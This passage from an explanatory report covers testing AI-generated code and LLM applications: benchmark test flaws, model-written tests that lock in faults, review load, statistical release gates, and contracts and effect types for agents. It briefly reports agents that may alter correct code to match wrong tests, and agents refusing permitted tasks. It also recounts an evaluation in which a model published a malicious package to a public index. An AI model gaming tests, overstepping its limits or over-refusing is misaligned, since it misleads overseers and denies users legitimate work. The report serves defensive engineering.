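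An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, better shows how much work such changes still need. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of these still had a fault in its main functionality, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing change mergeable. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task, so by this rough estimate the agent's work was still useful as a draft.

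### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject code that meets the request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

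In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One problem was to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

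These percentages apply to problems that were hard for a model and would be lower for the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500 even if all the others are sound. METR's maintainers found fewer wrong rejections. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. Both results can be right, because a badly written test that could reject a correct solution will also reject plenty of bad code. OpenAI looked for such tests, while METR checked whether the tests had actually rejected correct solutions.

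Flawed tests also make a pass harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the web framework Django. The model had evidently learned this in training, so its pass partly reflected memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

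In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review by AI agents, with a final human judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Many had the same faults as before, but some had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated review in 4.1%. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

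According to OpenAI, the tests were too strict because their writers wanted to check one particular change and weren't thinking about judging other solutions. This matters less in everyday work than in a benchmark, because an agent that can run the tests will see that `get_annotation` is missing and add it within seconds. A test with a wrong expected value is more dangerous, because an agent that can see the value may change correct code to match it.

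### When one model writes the code and the tests

The tests in these benchmarks at least came from people who had solved the problem. Many agents now write the tests for their own code, and those tests tend to record what the code does, whether or not that is correct.

Suppose the agent writes the refund function with the day-30 fault, `days < 30`, and the shop then asks it for tests. The agent reads its own function, calculates a refund of 2,500 cents for a 5,000-cent purchase returned on day 30, and writes a test that expects that amount. The test passes even though it covers the case the function gets wrong.

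A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, but it detects the fault only if it also has the right expected value. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured the two separately, using programs that five models wrote for four collections of exercises. They excluded 59% of the faulty programs because more than a quarter of the available tests triggered their faults. They then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, 6,066 in all. Suites of model-written tests triggered an average of 32% to 39% of these faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

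Engineers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Coverage was no help here because Hamidi and colleagues had selected every suite for the highest coverage the available tests allowed. A test that runs the faulty line and expects the faulty result adds as much coverage as a good test would. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a moderate relationship between coverage and bug detection, but the models had generated those tests from correct code, and an engineer who is checking whether code is correct can't assume that it is.

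Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested whether seeing the faulty code caused the problem. They took faulty programs written by five models and asked the same models for tests. In one condition, the request followed the faulty program in the same conversation, as in an ordinary session with a coding assistant. In the other, the model received only the task description in a new conversation. Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code.

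When a model could see the code, adding the description raised detection by only about 2 percentage points, which suggests that the model relied mainly on the code. Asking it to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests did not remove the disadvantage. When told to check its work, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

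A new conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but in this experiment it still left three quarters of the faults undetected. One likely reason is that a description that misled the model once can mislead it again. The models were mostly small, the exercises were short, and Konstantinou and colleagues excluded the most obvious faults, so the percentages may not apply to a strong agent on a real project. The independence assumption fails here because the code and the check come from the same misunderstanding, not because anyone has adapted to the check.

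### How wrong tests survive

A wrong test can remain in a project after the work that produced it is finished. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests through the histories of three Python libraries. They took 145 merged pull requests and inserted small artificial faults into the functions involved, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, without seeing the correct one, and had up to six turns to make it pass.

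| Library | Tests that lock in the fault | Tests that reveal it | Locked-in faults that last to the end | Locked-in faults that developers' tests later catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 85.5% | 36.3% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 82.8% | 6.1% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 7.6% |

A test "locks in" a fault if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. Most of the remaining tests either passed on both versions or failed on both, so they gave no information about the fault.

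Part of the imbalance arises because most test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault in that code fails, so the generator rewrites it or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept the ones that still failed after the last attempt. Keeping only passing tests makes sense for regression testing, which is meant to detect later changes in behaviour, but it becomes a problem when somebody takes those tests as evidence that the code was right to begin with. Older generators that use no language model have the same weakness.

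If an engineer at the shop corrects the fault by changing `<` to `<=`, the agent's test for day 30 fails and the CI gate blocks the change. The engineer then has to find out whether the code or the test is wrong, and the test makes the old behaviour look intentional.

The figures for how long these faults last should be read with some caution. The researchers put each fault back into every later version of the code unless someone had rewritten the lines concerned, and no user or developer in the simulation could complain about it. The results therefore show that ordinary development seldom removes such tests by accident, but not how long one would last after customers began to complain about missing money. The faults were also artificial, and a stronger model might recognise more of them.

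*The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (Meiklejohn, 2026) has no such controls, but it describes real faults in Zabriskie, an app for concert-goers that Christopher Meiklejohn builds mostly with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent had written more than 150 end-to-end tests, which operate the app through its screens as a user would, and all of them passed. When users tapped a button to say they were going to a show, the app was supposed to post the news in their friends' feed. A few days after this feature's release, Meiklejohn noticed that the feed was quiet. For some shows the program passed an empty identifier to the database, which rejected it, and the error-handling code hid the failure, so users saw a confirmation even though no post appeared.

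The agent's test checked that the button was on the page but never opened the feed. It didn't check the result users cared about, whereas the test in the day-30 example checked for the wrong value. Meiklejohn attributes this to agents writing tests for what they have just built, such as a button or a form, when they should test what the user is trying to do. In another case, a button for watching a livestream disappeared every evening because the program treated tonight's show as yesterday's. The tests had only checked for the button during the day.

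Meiklejohn now prefers to have agents run the app and record a video of the feature working, which someone who can't read code could also judge. He still keeps the test suite, because a video shows only that one feature works now. Nearly a quarter of the changes to his app are fixes, and many broke something else.

### More changes than reviewers

A human reviewer can notice problems that neither the agent nor its tests allowed for, such as a change that solves the wrong problem, duplicates existing code, or has a test that expects the wrong refund. But reviewers also miss problems. Meiklejohn had read the button's code himself and thought it looked right. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactoring changes it studied, and that many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from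 a static checker. A gate could have caught those warnings without taking up anybody's time.

Reviewers' time has become scarce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a written comment. AI review filled the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it reflected the gain in speed but not these changes in review.

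The same trend appears in a larger sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, they wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the figure was 46%, so reviewers seem to be paying less attention to everything. (Some of the decline could also mean that the code needed fewer comments.)

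Open-source projects can't require strangers to slow down. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) reports that the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. He argues that when work arrives faster than people can process it, they must either limit what comes in or drop some of it. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone not marked as trusted. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they labelled as AI slop without comment or review. In a few cases, their only stated reason was that the change looked AI-written.

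These maintainers are judging code by where it came from, a practice Necula's proof-carrying code was supposed to make unnecessary. Their choice is understandable, because checking who sent a change takes a second, reading it may take an hour, and a passing test suite isn't enough evidence to skip the reading. They will still reject some good work under this policy.

The alternative is to let AI do more of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of developers had no experience of AI review, and 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their own review. Ronacher expects a capable model to review every change before a person sees it, but he thinks people must still understand the result as long as they are accountable for it. An AI reviewer that reads only the code may also treat the code's behaviour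 as intended, as the test-writing models did. The shop can reduce that risk by giving the reviewer the refund policy and asking it to work out the right refunds before showing it the function.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads. For changes that people do review, Charoosaei and colleagues recommend comparing the expected values in generated tests with the specification. For the refund function, the reviewer would check a list of prices, days and refunds. The shop's manager can't read the code, but she would see from the list that a customer who returns a 50-dollar coat on day 30 should get more than 25 dollars. The list wouldn't show her that the code contains three copies of the deadlines, so an engineer still has to read the code from time to time.

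## Continuous integration when answers vary

When an engineer at the refund shop edits the refund function, the CI gate runs the tests. A failure usually means that the edit broke something, because the same tests passed just before the edit and nothing else has changed. That inference no longer holds when the edit is a new sentence in the prompt of the model that answers customers. The model may get a test email right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday with the same prompt, so a failure could mean that the new sentence made its answers worse, or only that the model happened to sample a worse answer.

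Making the model always choose its most probable token reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the next-token probabilities fluctuated. They say such fluctuations occur because other requests that a provider processes in the same batch slightly affect the calculation, and because successive requests may run on different hardware.

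### Flaky tests

Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem in its flaky tests, such as the refund test that passes at 11 p.m. and fails at midnight. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, cite a Google report that flaky tests caused 3.5% of its CI runs to fail. They had two models write tests for four database systems, and the new tests were slightly flakier than the existing ones. Of the 115 flaky tests they inspected, 72 expected results in an order that the program doesn't guarantee. An engineer can fix such a test by sorting the results before comparing them.

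The usual response, running a flaky test again, is reasonable for the refund function, which has one right answer for day 30. If the code is wrong, a good test should fail every time, so a pass on the second attempt points to a problem with the test or its environment. (There are exceptions. A fault in how parallel processes interact can come and go, and then the rerun hides a real bug.)

Rerunning failed tests is a bad idea for the model. Suppose it promises the wrong refund in 10% of its replies to a certain email. A gate that needs only one success in three attempts will pass this case 99.9% of the time, but a customer gets only one reply.

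Two very different numbers can describe the same model. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* independent tries, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

chance of success every time = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent try, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 73% chance of succeeding all three times. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of tries. Pass@k is the right measure for a coding agent if a reliable test can pick out the attempt that worked. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds needs pass^k, because three customers with the same problem should all get the right refund.

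Longer tasks seem to vary more. *ARIA* (2026), which describes an AI agent that tests the screens in cars, reports running six scenarios five times each on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scenarios with one to three steps always ended the same way, while those with more than seven steps were less stable. Most of the difference came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict, and these failures are easy to notice.

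### What a green run is worth

Suppose the shop's suite has 200 independent cases and the model passes each one 99% of the time. The chance that every case passes in a single run is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. Fowler's rule that one failure stops the build would therefore block a good version in 87% of runs. If the engineers kept rerunning the suite, this version would pass after seven or eight attempts on average. But rerunning would also let worse versions through. One that fails twice as often would need about 57 attempts on average, which a script could run overnight.

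A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After *n* independent runs with no failures, the highest failure rate *r* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

which makes *r* roughly 3/*n*. For 300 runs, that is about 1%. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 wrong ones.

It takes even more runs to compare two versions, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 90%, with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real fall of this size 80% of the time. The number of runs for each version is about

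(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 430

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many.

Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and an agent that costs 5 to 15 dollars per run, one check would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. But the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost only 227 dollars, or about 3 cents each, so a company that tests short emails can afford to repeat its tests far more often than one whose agents work for hours.

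A team can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, and Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer runs with a sequential test that does this. The test must be designed for early stopping, because repeating an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) offers a method for comparing models that lets a team check the results after every full pass through the benchmark.

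The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. If the gate compares 20 independent categories of email and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when nothing has changed. Testing each category at 0.25% keeps that chance below 5%, but the shop then needs about 820 runs of each version per category to detect the same fall. Testing fewer categories may work better.

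### A gate with an error bar

A more useful gate runs the old and new versions on the same *n* emails and looks at the cases where they differ. Let *L* be the number that only the old version passed and *G* the number that only the new one passed. The change in the pass rate is (*G* − *L*) / *n*, and its standard error is

√(*L* + *G* − (*G* − *L*)<sup>2</sup> / *n*) / *n*

A 95% error bar extends about two standard errors either side of the change.

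Suppose the old version passed 190 of 200 emails and the new one passed 180. If the new version failed 12 emails that the old one passed, and passed 2 that the old one failed, the error bar on the difference in pass rates runs from −8.6 to −1.4 percentage points, so the new version is very probably worse. If those counts were 20 and 10, the error bar runs from −10.3 to +0.3, and there may have been no real change. The totals alone can't distinguish these two situations.

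The shop also has to choose the largest drop it will tolerate, for example 1 point. The gate then blocks a version if the whole error bar is below −1 and passes it if the whole error bar is above −1. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the gate runs more cases. In the example, it would block the version that lost 12 cases and gained 2, and run more cases on the other. Passing can require many cases. A version that lost 20 cases and gained 24 out of 2,000 would pass, with an error bar from −0.45 to +0.85 points.

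Running each email several times makes the comparison more precise, but ten runs of one email are no substitute for ten different emails. The gate should average the runs for each email, then calculate the error bar from the number of emails.

Some failures are too serious to average into a pass rate, such as a refund to the wrong card or a reply that reveals another customer's address. One confirmed failure from a short list of these should block the release. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* describes a team that has heard of one toxic output, cannot reproduce it, and doesn't know whether to stop the launch. If the model produces such an output once in 1,000 tries, 100 further tries will miss it 90% of the time, so failing to reproduce it is no reason to dismiss it. Even 300 clean runs don't rule out a 1% failure rate, so the shop also needs to check each refund as it happens.

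There is little evidence yet on how well gates for AI applications work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 runs over four weeks, in which the gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two. No promoted build triggered a rejection later, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%, and the same gate judged the later runs. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a more direct test, which planted faults in the prompts. One fault cut the share of replies that followed policy by more than 90 percentage points, which any gate should catch. A subtler fault cut it by only 2 points on one dataset and still failed the gate. Catching the subtler fault is impressive only if the score normally moves by less than 2 points when nothing has changed.

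### Why a test set wears out

The error bar is misleading if engineers have tuned the model to the test cases, even by accident. Suppose an engineer tries 50 rewordings of the prompt, and none of them changes the true pass rate of 95%. If the scores vary independently, there is about a 74% chance that at least one rewording passes 98% or more of the 200 cases. The engineer keeps that rewording, and the shop records an improvement even though customers will see as many failures as before.

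*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) was the first careful treatment of this problem for a CI gate. A team writes a condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one", and chooses an error tolerance and a reliability level. The system then calculates how many labelled examples the test set needs. If the error bar includes the threshold, the result is "unknown", and the team decides in advance whether that counts as a pass or a failure.

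To estimate one model's accuracy to within *ε*, with a probability *δ* of being wrong, the system needs

*N* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*<sup>2</sup>)

examples. For *H* models whose results the developers never see, it divides *δ* by *H*. If the developers see each result, they can use it to choose the next model, so the models are no longer independent of the test set. After 32 pass-or-fail results there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible histories, more than four billion, and each could lead to a different next model. The test set has to be large enough to give the right answer for all of them, so the system divides *δ* by 2<sup>*H*</sup>. Because *δ* is inside a logarithm, the cost is bearable. These are the numbers of examples for 99.99% reliability:

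| Error tolerance | One model | 32 models, results hidden | 32 models, results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,843 | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| 1 point | 46,052 | 63,381 | 156,956 |

Renggli and colleagues then reduce these numbers by labelling only the examples on which the old and new models disagree. If the models disagree on 10% of examples, 2,188 labels per new model are enough for a 1-point tolerance. Labelling them takes about three hours at five seconds each. When a test set has supported as many decisions as it can, an alarm signals that a new one is needed, and the developers can use the old one while building later models.

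AI agents that improve other programs have made the problem more pressing, because they can propose hundreds of changes and test them all on the same examples. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of counting histories to this case. Its gate, REUSE, reports only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In the paper's experiment, a small model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest. With 2,000 test examples, a gate that accepted whichever change scored best made 13 acceptances per run, and 19% of them were not improvements when checked on 50,000 fresh examples. REUSE made about three acceptances per run, and all were real improvements. The final programs were almost equally good, gaining 7.04 points with the simple gate and 7.02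 with REUSE. The false acceptances therefore did little lasting damage on this task, and REUSE's advantage was that each decision could be trusted.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. A common explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear new records, which are rare and so reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more models can then be the best on at least one. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. The attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials when the feedback included scores on separate tasks, compared with 49% when the feedback included only new overall records. They leave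 open how often this happens in ordinary development.

The shop can't hide all its results, since engineers have to read failed replies to find out what went wrong. *Why green tests stopped meaning shipped*, an account by Fullscript, which makes software for health practitioners, recommends keeping one set of cases that engineers read and tune against and another that they never tune on.

### When the model changes and the code doesn't

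A CI gate tests what a team is about to release, but the model usually runs on another company's computers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the name "chat-latest" began to point to a newer model on 24 November and that the model behind the name will keep changing. An application that uses this name can therefore change its behaviour without any edit to its code. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for products instead.

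Engineers therefore pin the version by requesting a specific model that the provider has promised not to change. Fullscript advises also pinning the prompt, the index of documents the model searches and the test cases, because otherwise nobody can reproduce a result.

Pinning a model version works only if the provider keeps its promise not to change that version. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The method involves repeatedly requesting a single token and comparing its probabilities over time, which costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year. It can't identify the cause of a change or show whether customers would notice, and fewer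 than a quarter of the endpoints on a large marketplace return the probabilities it needs.

A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic promises not to update an existing model's weights or configuration, but it can change the software that serves the model. Between June and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped writing any reasoning at its low setting, where it had averaged 279 characters, and began refusing two questions about veterinary dilemmas. One measure of bias in its answers halved while another stayed the same to three decimal places, and a single average score could have hidden all these changes.

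*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had silently changed something. But ordinary sampling could also produce one pass and one failure, even if the model had not changed.

Teams can detect real changes by running a fixed set of cases on a schedule, even when they have released nothing, but they first need to know how much the answers normally vary. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* repeated identical questions days or weeks apart and found that 98.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers stayed the same, compared with 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. An overnight change in a tenth of the answers would therefore be alarming for Sonnet 4.5 but normal for Luna.

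A fixed set of test cases can't reveal that customers have started asking about something new. Fullscript also samples recent real conversations and scores them with the same checks. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that ordinary monitoring of errors and response times isn't enough, because a reply that ignores an instruction can still arrive on time and without an error message. The shop could also track how many customers dispute their refunds. If the numbers get worse, it can restore last week's prompt but not the provider's earlier software, so it may need a second model that has already passed the gate.

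### Whether evals are unit tests

Ido Pesok, an engineer at the web-hosting company Vercel, thinks the comparison with unit tests misleads people. *Evals Are Not Unit Tests* (Pesok, 2025) describes an app that counts letters in the names of fruit. Pesok asked it twice how many Rs are in "strawberry", got the right answer both times, and launched it. A user then asked the same question and got the answer two. Pesok rewrote the prompt and tested it ten times without a failure, but the same user asked about a list of eight fruits and got another wrong answer. Unit tests can cover the login page and the rest of the ordinary code, which he puts at 95% of the app, but the crucial 5% can still fail.

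The first failure came from variation between runs, and more repetition would have helped, because ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The second came from a question Pesok had not thought of, and he could have repeated the strawberry question 1,000 times without discovering it. He recommends collecting users' real questions and covering the whole range of what they ask.

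Pesok is right about unit tests in the narrow sense, but his remedy is still a test suite. He wants simple pass-or-fail scoring where possible, and he runs the evals in CI to see which cases each change fixed or broke. Chrome for Developers answers such doubts by saying that evals *are* tests and that engineers' existing skills carry over. Engineers have also long tested things that vary. A factory that buys a million screws accepts or rejects the batch after measuring a sample, and a website may have to answer 99% of requests within a second. Bhardwaj evaluates agents with a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for inspecting military supplies.

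The factory comparison is also weak because the shop can't sample next month's emails at random the way an inspector can sample screws from a batch. The shop's error bars apply to customers like those in the test set, and a new product or a postal strike can make them out of date.

### Who may overrule the gate

Someone has to be able to overrule the gate, because even a well-designed one will sometimes block a good change. But if the engineer who wrote the change can also lower the threshold from 95% to 93%, they can bypass the gate whenever they like. Renggli and colleagues separate the team that provides the test set and sets the required reliability from the team that submits models. In the strictest mode, their system emails the result to an address that the developers can't access. They concede that in practice the two teams may be the same people.

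Bad versions are more likely to pass if engineers can rerun the gate. If the gate wrongly accepts a certain bad version 5% of the time and the runs are independent, an engineer who can run it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting that version through. The team should fix the number of runs in advance and count every result.

Fullscript advises teams to decide beforehand which measures block a release and which only produce a warning, since "otherwise every regression turns into an argument". In its scheme, serious safety failures block a release, while a small rise in cost produces a warning. It also recommends naming an owner to review failures and keep the test cases up to date.

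At the refund shop, the manager could be responsible for the thresholds and the list of failures that always block a release. An engineer who wants a waiver would have to name the failed case, explain why the release can't wait, and give an end date for the waiver. If the manager signs a waiver every week, either the threshold is wrong or the shop is releasing versions it knows to be bad, and someone who isn't responsible for the release date should find out which.

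## Contracts and integration tests for agents

Even a version that passes the release gate will get some cases wrong. When the model only drafts replies, an employee can catch a mistake before the reply is sent. But if the refund shop lets an agent use the payment service, the agent may send the money before anyone reads its reply. The shop therefore needs to check each action before it takes effect.

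*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled with a "harness", the software that shows the model information, carries out its actions and stores the results. The model can only propose a call to a function such as `issue_refund`. Ordinary software in the harness has to make the call, and it can reject the proposal.

Checking an agent's actions also reveals faults that don't show in its final reply. Suppose an agent tells a customer that her $50 refund is on the way. In one run, it looks up the order and confirms that the returned coat has reached the warehouse. In another, it skips the lookup and happens to be right. The replies are identical, so only the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, shows that the agent issued the second refund without checking.

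### Contracts

In Meyer's method of design by contract, each part of a program comes with conditions that must hold before it runs (preconditions), after it finishes (postconditions) and throughout (invariants). A precondition of the refund function might be that the number of days is not negative, and a postcondition that the refund lies between zero and the price. An invariant for the shop's accounts might be that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. A failed precondition means the caller is at fault, and a failed postcondition means the function is.

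Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts these conditions to agents. Preconditions cover the evidence the agent needs and the authority of whoever is asking. A postcondition describes a set of acceptable outcomes, since a good agent might pay the refund, explain why it can't, or pass the case to a person. Invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. Song also wants contracts to distinguish missing evidence from a negative answer. If the warehouse database times out, the agent doesn't know whether the coat arrived, so it should say it can't decide yet. No controlled experiment has compared this method with others.

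According to Song, the contracts in Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) combine preconditions and invariants with governance policies and recovery steps, and a software library enforces these contracts while the agent runs. Because a model's behaviour varies, Bhardwaj defines contract satisfaction probabilistically and derives bounds on how far the behaviour can drift.

ContrAgent, a later system presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), goes back to definite verdicts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. For refunds, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee that the agent stays within the authorised amount. If the service fails, the agent has not broken its contract. Guarantees can also refer to earlier actions.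 In one of the paper's examples, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed 42 dollars, so ContrAgent blocks a 50-dollar refund even if the agent has approval.

Some obligations have no deadline. If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, an unfinished run can't violate it, because the agent might still send the confirmation. ContrAgent keeps the obligation open, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a violation only if the agent never sends it.

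Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each of seven fields, such as banking and hotels.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
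| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the procedure in its prompt, the agent refused many requests it should have granted, and the second model blocked even more of them. On a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%, because its checks don't depend on the model that runs the agent.

The benchmark suits contracts well because it supplies an explicit procedure with numerical limits, which few organizations have. Even so, when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs recorded from 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75% of them. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts covered. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio Labs' software.

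### Types for actions

ContrAgent checks an agent while it runs or afterwards. Effect types let a compiler do some of the checking in advance. An effect is anything a function does besides returning a value, such as sending an email or moving money. The first line of the refund function shows that it takes two whole numbers and returns one, but the function could also transfer money out of the shop's bank account without any change to that line. In a language with effect types, the line would have to include that effect.

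Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, present such a language for agents. Their main example is an agent that edits code. Adapted to refunds, it might begin like this:

```
spec ApprovedPayment = Approval.request >> Payment.send;

flow pay_out(r: Refund) -> unit
    ![Approval.request, Payment.send] ~ ApprovedPayment
```

The list after the exclamation mark contains the only outside operations that `pay_out` may perform, whether directly or through a function or agent it calls. The rule in the first line requires a request for approval before any payment. The compiler works out the orders in which the workflow could request these operations. If all of them obey the rule, it accepts the program, and if all of them break it, it rejects the program. If only some obey it, the compiler accepts the program but keeps a monitor that checks each request as it happens and stops the first one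 that would break the rule.

The rule also applies to test runs. A team can run the workflow with a stand-in that accepts payment requests but sends no money. Other effect systems then treat the payment as handled and drop it from the list. ETAS keeps a separate record of the request, so a workflow that pays before it asks fails the check even when no money moves.

Despite its name, `ApprovedPayment` only requires the agent to *request* approval, so an agent that pays after the manager has said no still obeys it. It also allows any number of payments after a single request. Tan and colleagues leave these problems to other code. An ordinary `if` statement checks the manager's reply, and the payment software checks that the consent covers the payment.

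Their proof also assumes that every outside action goes through an operation the compiler knows about, so a list of permitted operations doesn't protect against a connection that bypasses it. The paper describes an incident that shows how this assumption can fail. In a security evaluation at Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos 5 had been told that it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to a public index of Python software.

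The evidence for ETAS is limited so far. Part of a coding agent behaved as expected in ten scripted scenarios, and the compiler accepted two valid test programs and rejected four faulty ones. These results suggest that the compiler works as its designers intended, but they do not show how many real failures it would prevent.

### A refund agent, step by step

Barke and Murali propose checks both before and during a run. Their essay is a research agenda without experiments, but they work through the case of a refund agent in detail.

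Before the agent runs, a checker can examine the shape of its calls. A call to `issue_refund` needs the right name and arguments, and a refinement type can limit the refund to the order total. The checker can also check where each argument comes from. An order number should come from the customer's message, an earlier lookup or another approved source. If it doesn't, the model may have invented it.

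A call can satisfy both requirements and still come too early, before the customer has sent the coat back. The checker therefore looks for any way the agent could call `issue_refund` before it has evidence of the return. To avoid missing one, it covers more situations than can occur, so some of its warnings will be false alarms. A correct warning means the setup permits a bad run, even if none has happened yet.

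Once the agent is running, a monitor compares each proposed call with the trace so far. Barke and Murali give this example for order 4821:

| Agent's proposed action | Monitor's response |
|---|---|
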